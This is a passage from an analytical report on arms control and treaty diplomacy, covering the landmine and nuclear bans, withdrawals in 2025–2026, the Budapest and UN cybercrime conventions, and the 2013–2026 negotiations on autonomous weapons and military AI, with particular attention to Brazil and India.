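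The nuclear ban is newer than the landmine and cluster munitions treaties and has had less visible effect. Before the UN General Assembly's first vote in 2016, the United States urged its NATO allies to oppose the treaty because it could undermine the legitimacy of nuclear deterrence, so Washington at least took the possible stigma seriously. In 2018 ABP, a large Dutch pension fund, said it would sell its shares in makers of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the G20, which includes India and five other nuclear-armed states, called the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible", five months after the treaty's members had condemned all nuclear threats. But Russia's threats during the war in Ukraine are probably enough to explain the G20's wording.

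The first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended in New York on 4 December 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026), all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, but 26 countries that had signed without ratifying and 46 observers joined the 75 members. The members agreed on a UN-run programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help, but put off creating a trust fund. They also called on the nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control, because of the risks of adding AI to command and early-warning systems.

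Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, credited the conference with some influence on the absent powers. Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests, and France had expanded its law on compensating test victims. The timing suggests she may be right, but both measures deal with past explosions and do not affect existing weapons. The conference expressed alarm that the nuclear powers were modernising their arsenals.

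### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania was the first country to leave any of the three treaties. Its parliament voted in July 2024 to quit the cluster munitions ban, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. Lithuania had no cluster munitions at the time, but its government argued that Russia was using them and that the country should not deny itself a means of defence.

Less than two weeks later, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine ban. They said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown and their forces needed freedom of choice. Finland followed on 1 April. Its prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat but wanted more ways to prepare for a changing threat.

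The three Baltic states together gave formal notice in late June 2025 that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Finland did so in July and Poland in August. Each withdrawal took effect six months later, so all five countries had left by 20 February 2026.

Military leaders in some of these countries had seen no need to leave the treaty. Latvia's armed forces reviewed the question in January 2024 and advised against withdrawal. Their commander said that more modern weapons could achieve the same or a greater effect, and that guarding minefields around the clock would take many people. In December 2024 the commander of Estonia's forces told a parliamentary committee that they could meet their objectives within the treaty. Finland's military had written in 2022 that mines were not a critical capability. Russia's use of mines in Ukraine was already well known by then, so the politicians were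 responding at least partly to a changed mood, and perhaps to doubts about American protection.

All five withdrawing states had criticised Russia for using mines and had voted for the annual General Assembly resolution supporting the ban. At least 22 treaty members expressed concern about the withdrawals, including Brazil, Germany, Spain, Austria and Ireland. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines does not list France or Italy among them, and it describes the overall reaction as relatively muted. Brazil gave up nothing by protesting. A threat to reduce defence cooperation with Poland might have had more effect, but to carry it out, Germany or Spain would have had to weaken an ally that faces Russia.

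Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines from Polish manufacturers, equal to more than a quarter of the 55 million that the treaty's members have destroyed. Its officials have talked of exporting some to allies, and Finland plans to begin producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Lebanon joined the treaty during the same period, but this does not make up for the loss of five members in the region where a large war is most likely to test the ban.

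Ukraine could not leave in the same way. Withdrawal from the treaty takes effect after six months, but a state at war at that point remains bound until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine instead told the UN that it was suspending the treaty. It cited the general law of treaties, which allows suspension after a "fundamental change of circumstances", and argued that it had joined because it trusted Russia's 1994 promise not to attack it. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines replies that the treaty forbids mines "under any circumstances", allows no reservations and applies in wartime. This is the stronger argument, because an exception for invaded countries would cover most of the governments that ever want to lay mines. The National reports that Ukraine has still produced and used mines, including some that it 3D-printed or dropped from drones.

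### Stigma, or a promise that costs little

One reading of this record is that a treaty makes a weapon shameful even for countries that have not joined. The other is that it gathers promises from countries that had little use for the weapon anyway, and that those promises last only as long as the countries feel safe.

States have mostly joined bans on weapons they did not need, which suggests that stigma alone does not decide membership. Brazil joined the landmine ban after it had stopped making landmines, but it stayed out of the cluster munitions ban because it still sold those weapons. India has all three weapons and belongs to none of the treaties. The five countries that left the landmine ban are near Russia, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban.

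The destruction of stockpiles is harder to explain this way. Germany eliminated more than 60 million cluster bomblets, and 94 countries finished destroying their antipersonnel mines. Much of this stock was ageing, but armies usually keep old ammunition unless someone makes them get rid of it. Finland gave up mines it had long considered central to defending its eastern border.

In peacetime, the behaviour of states outside the treaty supports the stigma reading. Few of them export mines, and many say they would like to see mines gone. But armies also lost interest in mines for technical reasons, as Latvia's commander explained, and the two causes are hard to separate. Ukraine is a better test because its government badly wanted mines and the United States had stocks of them. The stigma may have delayed the deliveries, which began long after the invasion, but it did not prevent them.

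Casualty figures don't clearly show how much the mine ban treaty has helped. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured about 9,000 people in 1999 and roughly 3,500 in 2013, but much of that fall was probably due to clearance and the end of several wars. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the 2025 total of at least 6,929, the highest since 2020, partly to new use and production of mines. Myanmar and Syria accounted for half of the 2025 casualties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), and neither country has ever joined the treaty. The five withdrawals from the treaty came too late to affect the 2025 figure.

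The mine ban seems to have changed what states outside it thought they could do without embarrassment, though this restraint was weakest when they or their allies felt threatened. Bower concluded that going ahead without the great powers, rather than waiting for them, had not on balance harmed the cause. The later withdrawals from the treaty do not clearly refute him. A treaty that Washington could have signed in 1997 would have allowed mines in Korea and in mixed systems, and Poland might still have left it in 2026. But American membership could have made the transfers of mines to Ukraine harder.

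Bower also compared the mine ban with the International Criminal Court, which governments created in 1998 over American objections. The court changed the behaviour of non-members less than the mine ban did. He attributes this partly to the court requiring states to give up more sovereignty, and partly to its need for their money and cooperation, which gives powerful governments more chances to obstruct it. The mine ban needs little from powerful governments, because a member can destroy its own stocks and campaigners can report who is laying mines.

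Campaigners have proposed the same method for autonomous weapons. Whether it would work for frontier AI depends on what the treaty required. Middle powers could agree to keep certain models out of their own hospitals or armies even if the United States or China refused to join. If the treaty required inspections inside American and Chinese laboratories, it would face the same difficulty as the court, because the governments that stayed out would control access to what the inspectors needed to see.

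## Cybercrime treaties: who wrote the text and who would sign it

India refused the NPT and the weapons bans mainly because of their terms. When India declined to join the first international treaty on cybercrime, it also objected that other governments had written the text. States later negotiated a second cybercrime treaty at the United Nations, where every government could take part. Comparing who joined each treaty gives some idea of how much a role in drafting affects whether governments join.

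### The Budapest Convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation that is separate from the EU and now has 46 members, opened the Convention on Cybercrime for signature in Budapest in November 2001. Its parties must criminalise acts such as hacking and computer fraud, empower their police to secure electronic evidence, and help with one another's investigations. The United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa helped the Europeans draft it. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Budapest to Hanoi* (2025), some governments in the Global South dismissed the result as a European convention because so few outside countries had taken part. Some former colonies also thought it paid too little attention to state sovereignty. A country outside the Council can join only by invitation, which requires every existing party's consent.

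India stayed out of the convention over both authorship and sovereignty. EU Cyber Direct, an EU-funded research project, reports that India considered the convention discriminatory because it had no part in the drafting, and that it also objected to Article 32(b). This clause lets police in one member country obtain data stored in another without asking that country's government, if someone with legal authority over the data agrees. The consent requirement narrows the clause, but a company can give consent without the government being told. India nevertheless brought its own cybercrime law largely into line with the convention.

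India does not always insist on helping to write the treaties it joins. *India and the Budapest Convention*, by the Indian research group Internet Democracy Project, points out that in 2012 India joined a Council of Europe and OECD tax convention it had not negotiated. The paper suggests that India's real difficulty with the Budapest Convention was how a narrow group of drafters had shaped the text.

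Brazil also complained for years that it had no say in the convention, and it preferred a UN treaty. The Council invited it to join in December 2019, and it acceded in November 2022 without any change to the text. The invitation came under President Jair Bolsonaro, who favoured closer ties with Washington, but his successor, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, still brought the convention into Brazilian law in 2023. Brazilian investigators wanted faster access to evidence held abroad. Membership also gave Brazil, unlike India, a seat on the committee of parties, which drafts additions to the convention.

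The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties to the convention as of June 2026. Even if these include all 46 Council members and the United States, Canada and Japan, at least 33 are countries that neither belong to the Council nor helped to draft the text. Evidently, many governments will join a treaty they did not help to write if it offers them something useful.

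### A Russian proposal and a divided vote

Russia proposed a UN convention in 2017 as an alternative to the Budapest Convention. On 27 December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to set up a committee to draft one. The roll call for the UN General Assembly's *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (2019) shows that India voted in favour, Brazil abstained, and the United States and all 27 of today's EU states voted against. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Press release on the UN General Assembly vote* (2019) lists India as a co-sponsor of the resolution. According to the Indian newspaper Udayavani, the American delegate said that governments did not agree on the need for a new treaty and that drafting one would stifle existing work against cybercrime.

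The states that lost the vote then took part in the negotiations. In 2021 the Assembly told the committee to seek consensus but allowed it to vote if that failed, so no single government could block the text. Brazil proposed the amendment requiring a two-thirds majority for substantive decisions, so Russia could not pass its own draft with only the 79 votes it had in 2019. The UN summary of the debate mentions both support for delegates from developing countries and the major changes Russia had made to its proposal to win broader backing.

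More than 150 countries took part in negotiating the UN Convention against Cybercrime over nearly five years. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 24 December 2024, and it received 72 signatures when it opened in Hanoi on 25–26 October 2025. By early November 2026 it had 95 signatures and three ratifications, according to Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026). It needs 40 ratifications to take effect, so it does not yet bind any country.

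### What each side gained

Russia obtained a worldwide treaty negotiated at the UN, but without most of the provisions it wanted. Russia, China, Iran and India asked for many more offences, including speech that promotes extremism or threatens national security. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, reports that a coalition of democracies largely determined the outcome and kept these offences out. States that support them can propose them again from 2027, when negotiations on an additional protocol may start.

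Western governments got a list of offences fairly close to the Budapest Convention's, and human-rights clauses. Poorer countries got a round-the-clock contact network, procedures for recovering stolen money, and promises of training and technical help, most of it voluntary. India won language protecting its sovereignty over data transfers, and the text has no equivalent of Budapest's Article 32(b).

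India also had a practical reason to want the treaty. Hindustan Times' *Brics backed UN cybercrime treaty at Delhi summit* reports that Indian losses to cybercrime tripled in a year, to about 228 billion rupees in 2024, and that much of the evidence is held abroad. A formal request to the United States for account data took about ten months on average, according to a 2013 American estimate, but companies may delete server logs within days. The UN convention lets a country ask another to preserve data at once, before making a full request for it.

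The treaty would help India most if the United States joined, because Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp are based there. But the US government sent no senior representative to Hanoi and was still reviewing the treaty in September 2026. The United States already has a working cybercrime treaty, the Budapest Convention, with 81 other countries, so it has less to gain from a new one than India does.

### The human-rights objection and the safeguards

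The UN convention lets governments collect and share electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum prison sentence of at least four years, even if nobody used a computer to commit it. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, objects in *Countries are hiding censorship in ‘cybercrime’ bills* that many countries punish criticism of the government that severely. A state could ask another government for a critic's data and require it to keep the request secret. FIRE adds that the threshold gives governments a reason to lengthen sentences for speech so that their requests qualify.

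Defenders of the treaty point to three articles. Under Article 6(2), nothing in the treaty permits the suppression of human rights. Article 24 requires limits, oversight and remedies for investigative powers. Article 40(22) lets a government refuse help if it has substantial grounds to believe the request is meant to punish someone for reasons such as their religion, ethnic origin or political opinions. Hindustan Times reports that Russia, China and Iran tried and failed to weaken these provisions.

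The right to refuse helps a Russian dissident whose email is stored in Germany, because German officials can reject Russia's request, but it doesn't help if the data is in a country willing to cooperate. Article 24 also leaves the details to each country's own law, which is the source of the weak protections.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists the reservations of the first three states to ratify, Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, and none of them excludes the three safeguard articles. Qatar did reject the provisions on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, citing Islamic law. These ratifications don't yet support the Hindustan Times report that several states have signalled that they will treat the safeguards as optional by making reservations. But all three states opted out of the clause that would let another member take a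 dispute to the International Court of Justice, which removes the main way for another government to enforce the safeguards in court.

FIRE's evidence on sentencing is suggestive at most. FIRE cites a Malaysian bill, passed in 2026, that punishes some realistic fabricated content with up to seven years in prison. The campaign group Article 19 fears the bill could cover satire. Malaysia has signed the convention, but governments were passing laws like this long before it existed.

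### Whether a seat brought signatures

Comparing the 2019 roll call with the Dutch Treaty Database's list of signatures shows how many of the states that asked for a UN treaty have signed it.

| Position in the 2019 vote | States | Signed at Hanoi | Signed by 20 October 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 79 | 35 | 44 | 56% |
| Abstained | 33 | 14 | 16 | 48% |
| Against, EU states | 27 | 13 | 18 | 67% |
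| Against, other states | 33 | 4 | 10 | 30% |
| Did not vote | 21 | 4 | 5 | 24% |

The EU itself and Palestine account for the other two signatures.

Outside the EU, states that asked for the treaty have signed at almost twice the rate of those that opposed it. But 35 of the 79 states that asked for it had still not signed after a year, including Pakistan, Kenya and Singapore. Benin and Cameroon co-sponsored the Russian resolution, then joined the Budapest Convention before the UN talks ended, and have not signed the UN treaty.

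The vote shows which governments wanted a new treaty, not which ones helped write it. Almost every government could attend the talks, so attendance alone cannot explain why only some signed. What a government got into the text seems to matter more. The EU states, which coordinate their positions, had called the project unnecessary, but two-thirds of them signed once the text resembled a treaty they already accepted and contained safeguards they had asked for.

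India took part in drafting the convention, with some success, but did not sign it at Hanoi. On 12 September 2026 it hosted a BRICS summit whose declaration encouraged all states to sign and ratify the convention, "in accordance with domestic laws, processes and procedures". Hindustan Times noted that India could use this phrase equally well to support signing or to excuse further delay. The newspaper listed three difficulties with ratification: most offences under India's main cybercrime law carry sentences below the four-year threshold, India would have to deal with requests from Pakistan and China, and the United States might never join.

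India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, signed the UN convention thirteen days after the summit (IANS, *EAM Jaishankar signs UN cybercrime convention*, 2026). The three difficulties remained, but India can put off dealing with them because signing only obliges a state not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Brazil signed at Hanoi and is now involved in both treaties, though it too has yet to ratify the UN one.

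A role in drafting a treaty therefore looks more like a bargaining demand than a fixed condition of joining. The demand gave India a respectable reason to reject the Budapest Convention and a way to shape the alternative. But refusing to join also kept India out of a cooperation network for two decades, and that network included the United States, its most important source of electronic evidence.

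### Swing states in internet governance

Before the cybercrime vote, governments had already fought over who should write the rules for the internet. In December 2012, members of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, met in Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty on international telecommunications. Russia and China wanted governments to have more control over the internet. The United States and most other rich democracies defended the existing arrangement, in which companies, technical bodies and civil society share the work with governments. Eighty-nine states signed the new treaty and 55 publicly opposed it. Brazil signed alongside Russia and China, while GPPi's *The Future Internet World Order* (2014) lists India among the opponents.

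The split led researchers to look for "swing states", the American term for states that either party can win. Early lists relied on anecdotes or on ready-made groups such as India, Brazil and South Africa. *Tipping the Scale* (Maurer and Morgus, 2014) took a more systematic approach, using each country's vote in Dubai and its membership of international organisations to identify 30 potential swing states with a mixed orientation. Brazil and India were on the list, but the paper argued that Mexico, Indonesia, Turkey, Ghana and Malaysia deserved more attention.

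RUSI's *Competing for the Middle Ground in Internet Governance* explains why such countries matter so much in bodies like the International Telecommunication Union, where each state has one vote and Ghana's counts as much as China's. The study's weakness is that it relies heavily on a single conference. It shows which states might move between the camps, but not whether others would follow them.

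The later cybercrime vote is a rough test of the idea. Of the seven countries just named, India, Indonesia and Malaysia voted for the Russian resolution in 2019 and the other four abstained. None sided with the United States, and all but Mexico have since signed the convention. These swing states helped decide where governments would negotiate, but Western states then won much of the argument about content, and the final text was closer to their preferences than to Russia's. Elections have no equivalent of this second stage, which complicates any plan that relies only on winning these states' votes to get them to broker an AI agreement.

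*Cyber Statecraft and the Middle Ground* (Devanny and Laudrain, 2026) concludes from the policies of Brazil, India and South Africa that Western governments should offer these countries mutual benefits, such as help with building up their cyber defences, and stop treating them as undecided countries to be won over. India's interest in recovering stolen money and Brazil's interest in obtaining evidence from abroad both support this advice.

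### Brazil's meeting in São Paulo

Brazil tried a different way of writing rules in April 2014. Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, had leaked documents showing that the United States spied on President Dilma Rousseff's communications. She responded by hosting NETmundial, a meeting in São Paulo where governments, companies, engineers and civil society groups drafted principles for internet governance together. The final statement endorsed this shared approach and applied the right to privacy to online surveillance, though in milder language than many activists wanted.

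This put Brazil closer to the American model of governance sixteen months after it had signed the Dubai treaty, even as it was protesting against American spying. Neither the United States nor Russia had called the meeting, so it was hard to describe the result as a tool of either. But Russia, Cuba and India declined to endorse it. India, which had rejected the Dubai treaty, thought governments should have the leading role. It had been free to take part in the drafting, but it objected partly because the process was so unusually open.

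### Two tracks on cyber norms

The UN has also discussed how states themselves should behave online. A small Group of Governmental Experts first met in 2004, and in 2015 a later group agreed on eleven voluntary norms. For example, states should not attack one another's critical infrastructure or knowingly let others use their territory for cyberattacks. The next group ended in 2017 after its members disagreed about self-defence and the law of war.

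The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* recounts how the General Assembly created two rival tracks in 2018. Russia sponsored a working group open to every UN member, and the United States backed another small expert group. The Russian resolution received 119 votes and the American one 138. With 193 members, at least 64 states must have voted for both, a simple form of multi-alignment. Both tracks reaffirmed the eleven norms in 2021. The open group then continued alone until a single permanent mechanism replaced it. Like the earlier groups, the new mechanism cannot bind anyone.

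The Indian Express column argues that the norms were possible only because the main adversaries took part, and that AI changes too fast for a process that needs a decade. Brazilian diplomats chaired the expert groups that reported in 2015 and 2021. India had no expert on the 2015 group, which had only twenty members, but it accepted the norms. It had much less to lose from voluntary norms than from a treaty with a clause like Article 32(b).

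## The talks on autonomous weapons and military AI, 2013 to 2026

Governments have argued since 2013 about rules for weapons that choose their own targets. Brazil wants a treaty and India has resisted one, but both have defended the same forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in Geneva, which decides by consensus.

### Weapons that select their own targets

An autonomous weapon selects a target and attacks it without a person approving the strike. A drone whose pilot chooses each target by remote control is not an autonomous weapon. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of a target, such as the shape of a tank. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

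Autonomous weapons do not need AI. An antipersonnel mine explodes without anyone deciding to strike at that moment, and Exame's *Conferência da ONU sobre 'robôs assassinos' chega à reta final sem consenso* (2026) lists mines among the weapons with some autonomy that have existed for decades. But AI can let a weapon search for more kinds of target over a wider area, and can make its behaviour harder to predict or explain.

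The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Critics doubt that a machine can make such judgements and ask who would be held responsible for an unlawful killing. Russia replies that autonomous weapons can outperform a human operator and make fewer errors.

Many proposals for new law would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes banning weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict or control, and weapons that target people directly. A system that shoots down incoming missiles could remain legal under such rules, with limits on where and how long it operates.

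### Why the talks stayed in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. It covers weapons such as mines and blinding lasers in separate protocols, so a protocol on autonomous weapons would fit its structure. The parties agreed in 2013 to discuss such weapons and set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. India chaired the group in 2017, and Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) credits India with an instrumental role in the eleven non-binding principles the group later affirmed.

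Governments on both sides had reasons to keep the talks there. The military powers could block anything they disliked. Supporters of a treaty wanted those powers to take part, since a ban would achieve little if the main producers ignored it. Poland told other governments in 2023 that alternative forums often lacked technical and diplomatic capacity.

As expected, the consensus rule allowed states to block negotiations on binding rules at the CCW's review conference in December 2021. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) attributed this mainly to Russia, the United States, India and Israel. It listed 40 states that wanted new law, including Brazil, Austria and Spain, but not France or Germany. China was on the list only as a supporter of a ban on use, which would still let countries develop the weapons. The United States proposed two years of work on a voluntary code of conduct but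 found little support. The conference settled on ten days of talks in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures.

The experts later began drafting elements of an "instrument", a word that can mean either a treaty or a voluntary text. In September 2026, under Dutch leadership, they agreed on those elements without deciding whether the rules would be binding. According to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

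### Four votes in New York

Supporters of new rules also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Every UN member can vote in its First Committee, which votes on disarmament texts before the full Assembly does. The committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons every year from 2023 to 2026.

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained | India | Brazil | France and Germany | United States | Russia | China |
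|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Against | For | For | For | Against | Abstained |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Abstained | For | For | For | Against | Abstained |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Not against | For | For | Against | Against | Abstained |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Not against | For | Not against | Against | Against | Abstained |

"Not against" means that a state voted for the text, abstained or missed the vote. For 2026, Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* names all five opponents but only three of the nine states that abstained: Iran, China and Saudi Arabia. France very probably voted in favour, since a week before the vote it had joined about fifty countries in calling human control over the use of force urgent, but India's vote is harder to guess.

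The votes in the full Assembly were similar. It adopted the 2024 resolution by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions (Klare, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*), and the 2025 resolution by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions (United Nations, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

Support in the First Committee stayed between 91 and 93 percent of participating states as the resolutions became more demanding. The 2023 text requested a report from the Secretary-General, and the 2024 text set up consultations in New York open to every state. The 2025 text asked the CCW's parties to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiation" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2025), and the 2026 text called for negotiations. The steady majority for these increasingly demanding texts is better evidence of support than one large vote for a vague text would be.

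The United States moved the other way. In 2023 it voted in favour, though it warned against any parallel process that would undermine the Geneva experts. Either the more demanding text or Donald Trump's return to office could explain its later votes against. By October 2026 it was voting with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. With the United States opposed and China abstaining, nobody could plausibly call the resolution a tool of either leading AI power.

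### India's explanations of its votes

India was one of five states to vote against the 2023 resolution, along with Russia, Belarus, Mali and Niger. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, India's delegate said the CCW was the right forum because it balanced military necessity against humanitarian concerns. He wanted the experts to build on their existing work and deepen their common understanding of definitions, and he said parallel processes duplicated effort and resources.

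India also objected to the content of the resolution. It cast the only vote against a paragraph affirming that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons, and the only vote against a paragraph expressing concern about an arms race and a lower threshold for conflict.

A later statement helps to explain the vote on international law. In 2025 the First Committee considered a separate resolution on military AI, which includes not only weapons but also software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets. India voted in favour but abstained on two paragraphs. *India's Explanations of Vote* (2025), from the Permanent Mission of India to the UN, says that humanitarian law governs armed conflict and that India does not accept human rights obligations there. The difference matters because human rights law generally allows officials to kill only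 to protect life, while humanitarian law lets soldiers attack enemy combatants who pose no immediate threat.

The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) shows that Brazil co-sponsored the military AI resolution, which passed by 163 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. Brazil and China voted for the two paragraphs on which India abstained, and only the United States voted against them. India was thus willing to support a broad UN resolution on military AI. It resisted the autonomous weapons texts on narrower grounds, namely where states would write the rules and which body of law they would cite.

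India has also become less isolated, because it moved away from outright opposition while the United States moved towards it. India may still not want a treaty. Once Washington and Moscow both openly opposed one, India could avoid voting against 160 countries and remain confident that the CCW would not adopt binding rules soon.

### The voluntary declarations

Outside the UN, some governments tried to agree on principles for military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which were held in The Hague in February 2023, Seoul in September 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The United States used the first summit to announce its own *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which, like the texts from the summits, is not binding.

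| Text | States endorsing | United States | China | India | France and Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague (2023) | About 60 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| American declaration (2023) | More than 50 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul (2024) | About 60 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| REAIM text, A Coruña (2026) | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No | No | Yes |

The call to action at The Hague mostly recognised the opportunities and risks of military AI and asked governments to keep discussing them. It was vague enough for both Washington and Beijing to support. The American declaration did not ban any weapon, but it was more practical. Its supporters said they would have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train the people who operate AI systems, test the systems throughout their life cycles, and keep the ability to switch off any that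 behaved in unintended ways.

The Seoul blueprint added that humans must remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and China did not endorse it. At A Coruña, governments considered principles on human responsibility, clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing. This time the United States also declined to endorse the text, although much of it resembled what the United States had proposed three years earlier.

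India attended the REAIM summits without endorsing any of their texts. This counts against the view that India signs whatever demands little of it, because these declarations created no legal duties. India may have worried that voluntary principles would become expectations before it had developed its own systems, or that a group convened by the Netherlands and South Korea was again writing rules for others. The second explanation fits India's vote for the UN resolution on military AI, on which every member state had a say. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored that resolution too, so India probably cared more about the forum than about who wrote the text.

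Brazil did not endorse the American declaration either. Its record at the REAIM summits is less well documented, but it co-sponsored the 2025 resolution, which shows that it was willing to work with the two governments behind the summits. Brazil objects to voluntary texts mainly because they may take the place of a treaty. Human Rights Watch made the same argument in 2021, saying that voluntary measures would pave the way for widespread development and use of autonomous weapons.

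The fall from about 60 supporters to 35 shows how fragile such non-binding texts are. After a change of government, the United States stopped supporting principles it had promoted, and it did not have to withdraw from anything to do so. A state leaving the landmine treaty, by contrast, had to withdraw formally and explain why.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties hold a review conference about every five years, so the one in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 was the best opportunity since 2021 to start negotiations. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president called for a treaty by 2026. In early September 2026 Brazil spoke for 47 states in favour of binding rules, and Algeria did the same for the African countries.

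Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a legally binding instrument. Belgium's support was the most surprising, because it is the only NATO member in the group, depends on American protection, and was proposing something that Washington opposed.

In early October the United States had offered an alternative, a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument. Campaigners and the ICRC wanted the work done in one year. The Russian government said existing law was enough. In 2023 it had opposed both a binding instrument and a moratorium on developing or using the weapons.

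Russia began obstructing before the delegates had adopted an agenda. It objected to observers, especially the EU. Excélsior describes this as an attempt to stop the EU from denouncing the war in Ukraine at the conference. Russia later demanded many changes to the final document. On the last day, a diplomat told reporters that only one delegation was still actively opposing the start of negotiations. The diplomat did not name it, but Exame identifies Russia as the main obstacle.

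Other accounts give the United States a larger role. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes a Swissinfo report that lists the United States among the opponents of a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, which nearly 100 countries had supported. Khaama Press, summarising Reuters, adds Israel to the opponents. These accounts are compatible if the United States could accept negotiations on voluntary rules but not on a treaty, while Russia resisted any negotiations.

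The talks ran past midnight on Friday. Jovem Pan's *Países abrem caminho para acordo global sobre a regulamentação de armas autônomas* reports that delegates gathered around the Russian representative during what was meant to be a short break, and that fifteen of them later withdrew to a staircase to talk quietly. The conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" but accepted "elaborate".

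Under the compromise, the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and will recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Thöni said they would work out which weapons humanitarian law could prohibit and which it could only regulate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a significant achievement and said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. A News also reports that procedural disputes prevented the conference from reviewing how well states carry out the convention's existing rules.

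The parties had already agreed in 2021 to "elaborate" possible measures. They must now elaborate an international instrument whose main elements they have discussed. But the experts and the parties who will receive their recommendation both decide by consensus, so the United States or Russia can still block a binding protocol in 2028.

### Brazil's treaty and India's veto

Brazil argues that a treaty is needed because the technology is advancing faster than diplomacy and voluntary rules will not restrain the states building the weapons. Its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told reporters in Geneva that some countries have the power and others have the majority. A treaty is one of the few ways the majority might restrain the powerful countries, although those countries would have to join it.

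Brazil would also give up less under a ban than the military powers would. The Carnegie Endowment's list of countries reported to be investing in autonomous weapons includes China, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Turkey, Britain and the United States, but not Brazil. Brazil's support for a ban therefore resembles its support for the landmine treaty, which also required it to give up little. Its argument may still be right, but its endorsement is less surprising and so less informative.

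India's case for the CCW has some merit. Rules are more likely to affect the main producers' conduct if those producers helped to write them, and several parallel processes could produce conflicting definitions. India also has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours, China and Pakistan. Pakistan supports binding rules. According to a French researcher quoted by Excélsior, China maintains a calculated ambiguity, favouring a binding instrument "when conditions have matured". If India gave up autonomous weapons while China kept them, it would be in much the same position that it refused to accept under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

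India's call for more work on definitions is the weaker part of its case. It was reasonable in 2017, but by September 2026 the experts had agreed on the elements of an instrument, and they could settle the remaining definitions in negotiations, as governments usually do. Asking for further discussion also suits a state that wants to keep its options open, because discussion sounds constructive and can go on indefinitely.

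In 2021, Human Rights Watch named India among the states that blocked a treaty mandate, but none of the main reports of the 2026 conference does so. The consensus rule makes this omission hard to interpret. If Russia and the United States refuse openly, other governments with doubts can stay silent and get the same result. India may have softened its position, or it may not have needed to object.

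### What 163 votes could and could not do

The votes gave the demand for rules considerable perceived legitimacy. Supporters came from every region and included American allies, neutral states and members of BRICS. The process was also open, since any UN member could speak and vote. The ICRC drew on this legitimacy after the conference, when it urged governments to deliver what 163 states had called for.

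Whether this legitimacy changed any government's policy is less clear. The United States moved from proposing a code of conduct in 2021 to proposing an instrument in 2026, and Russia accepted a mandate that could in theory lead to the binding protocol it had rejected. Pressure from the majority may have contributed to both changes. But the war in Ukraine had also made the subject more urgent, and both governments kept their vetoes, so they risked little by making these concessions.

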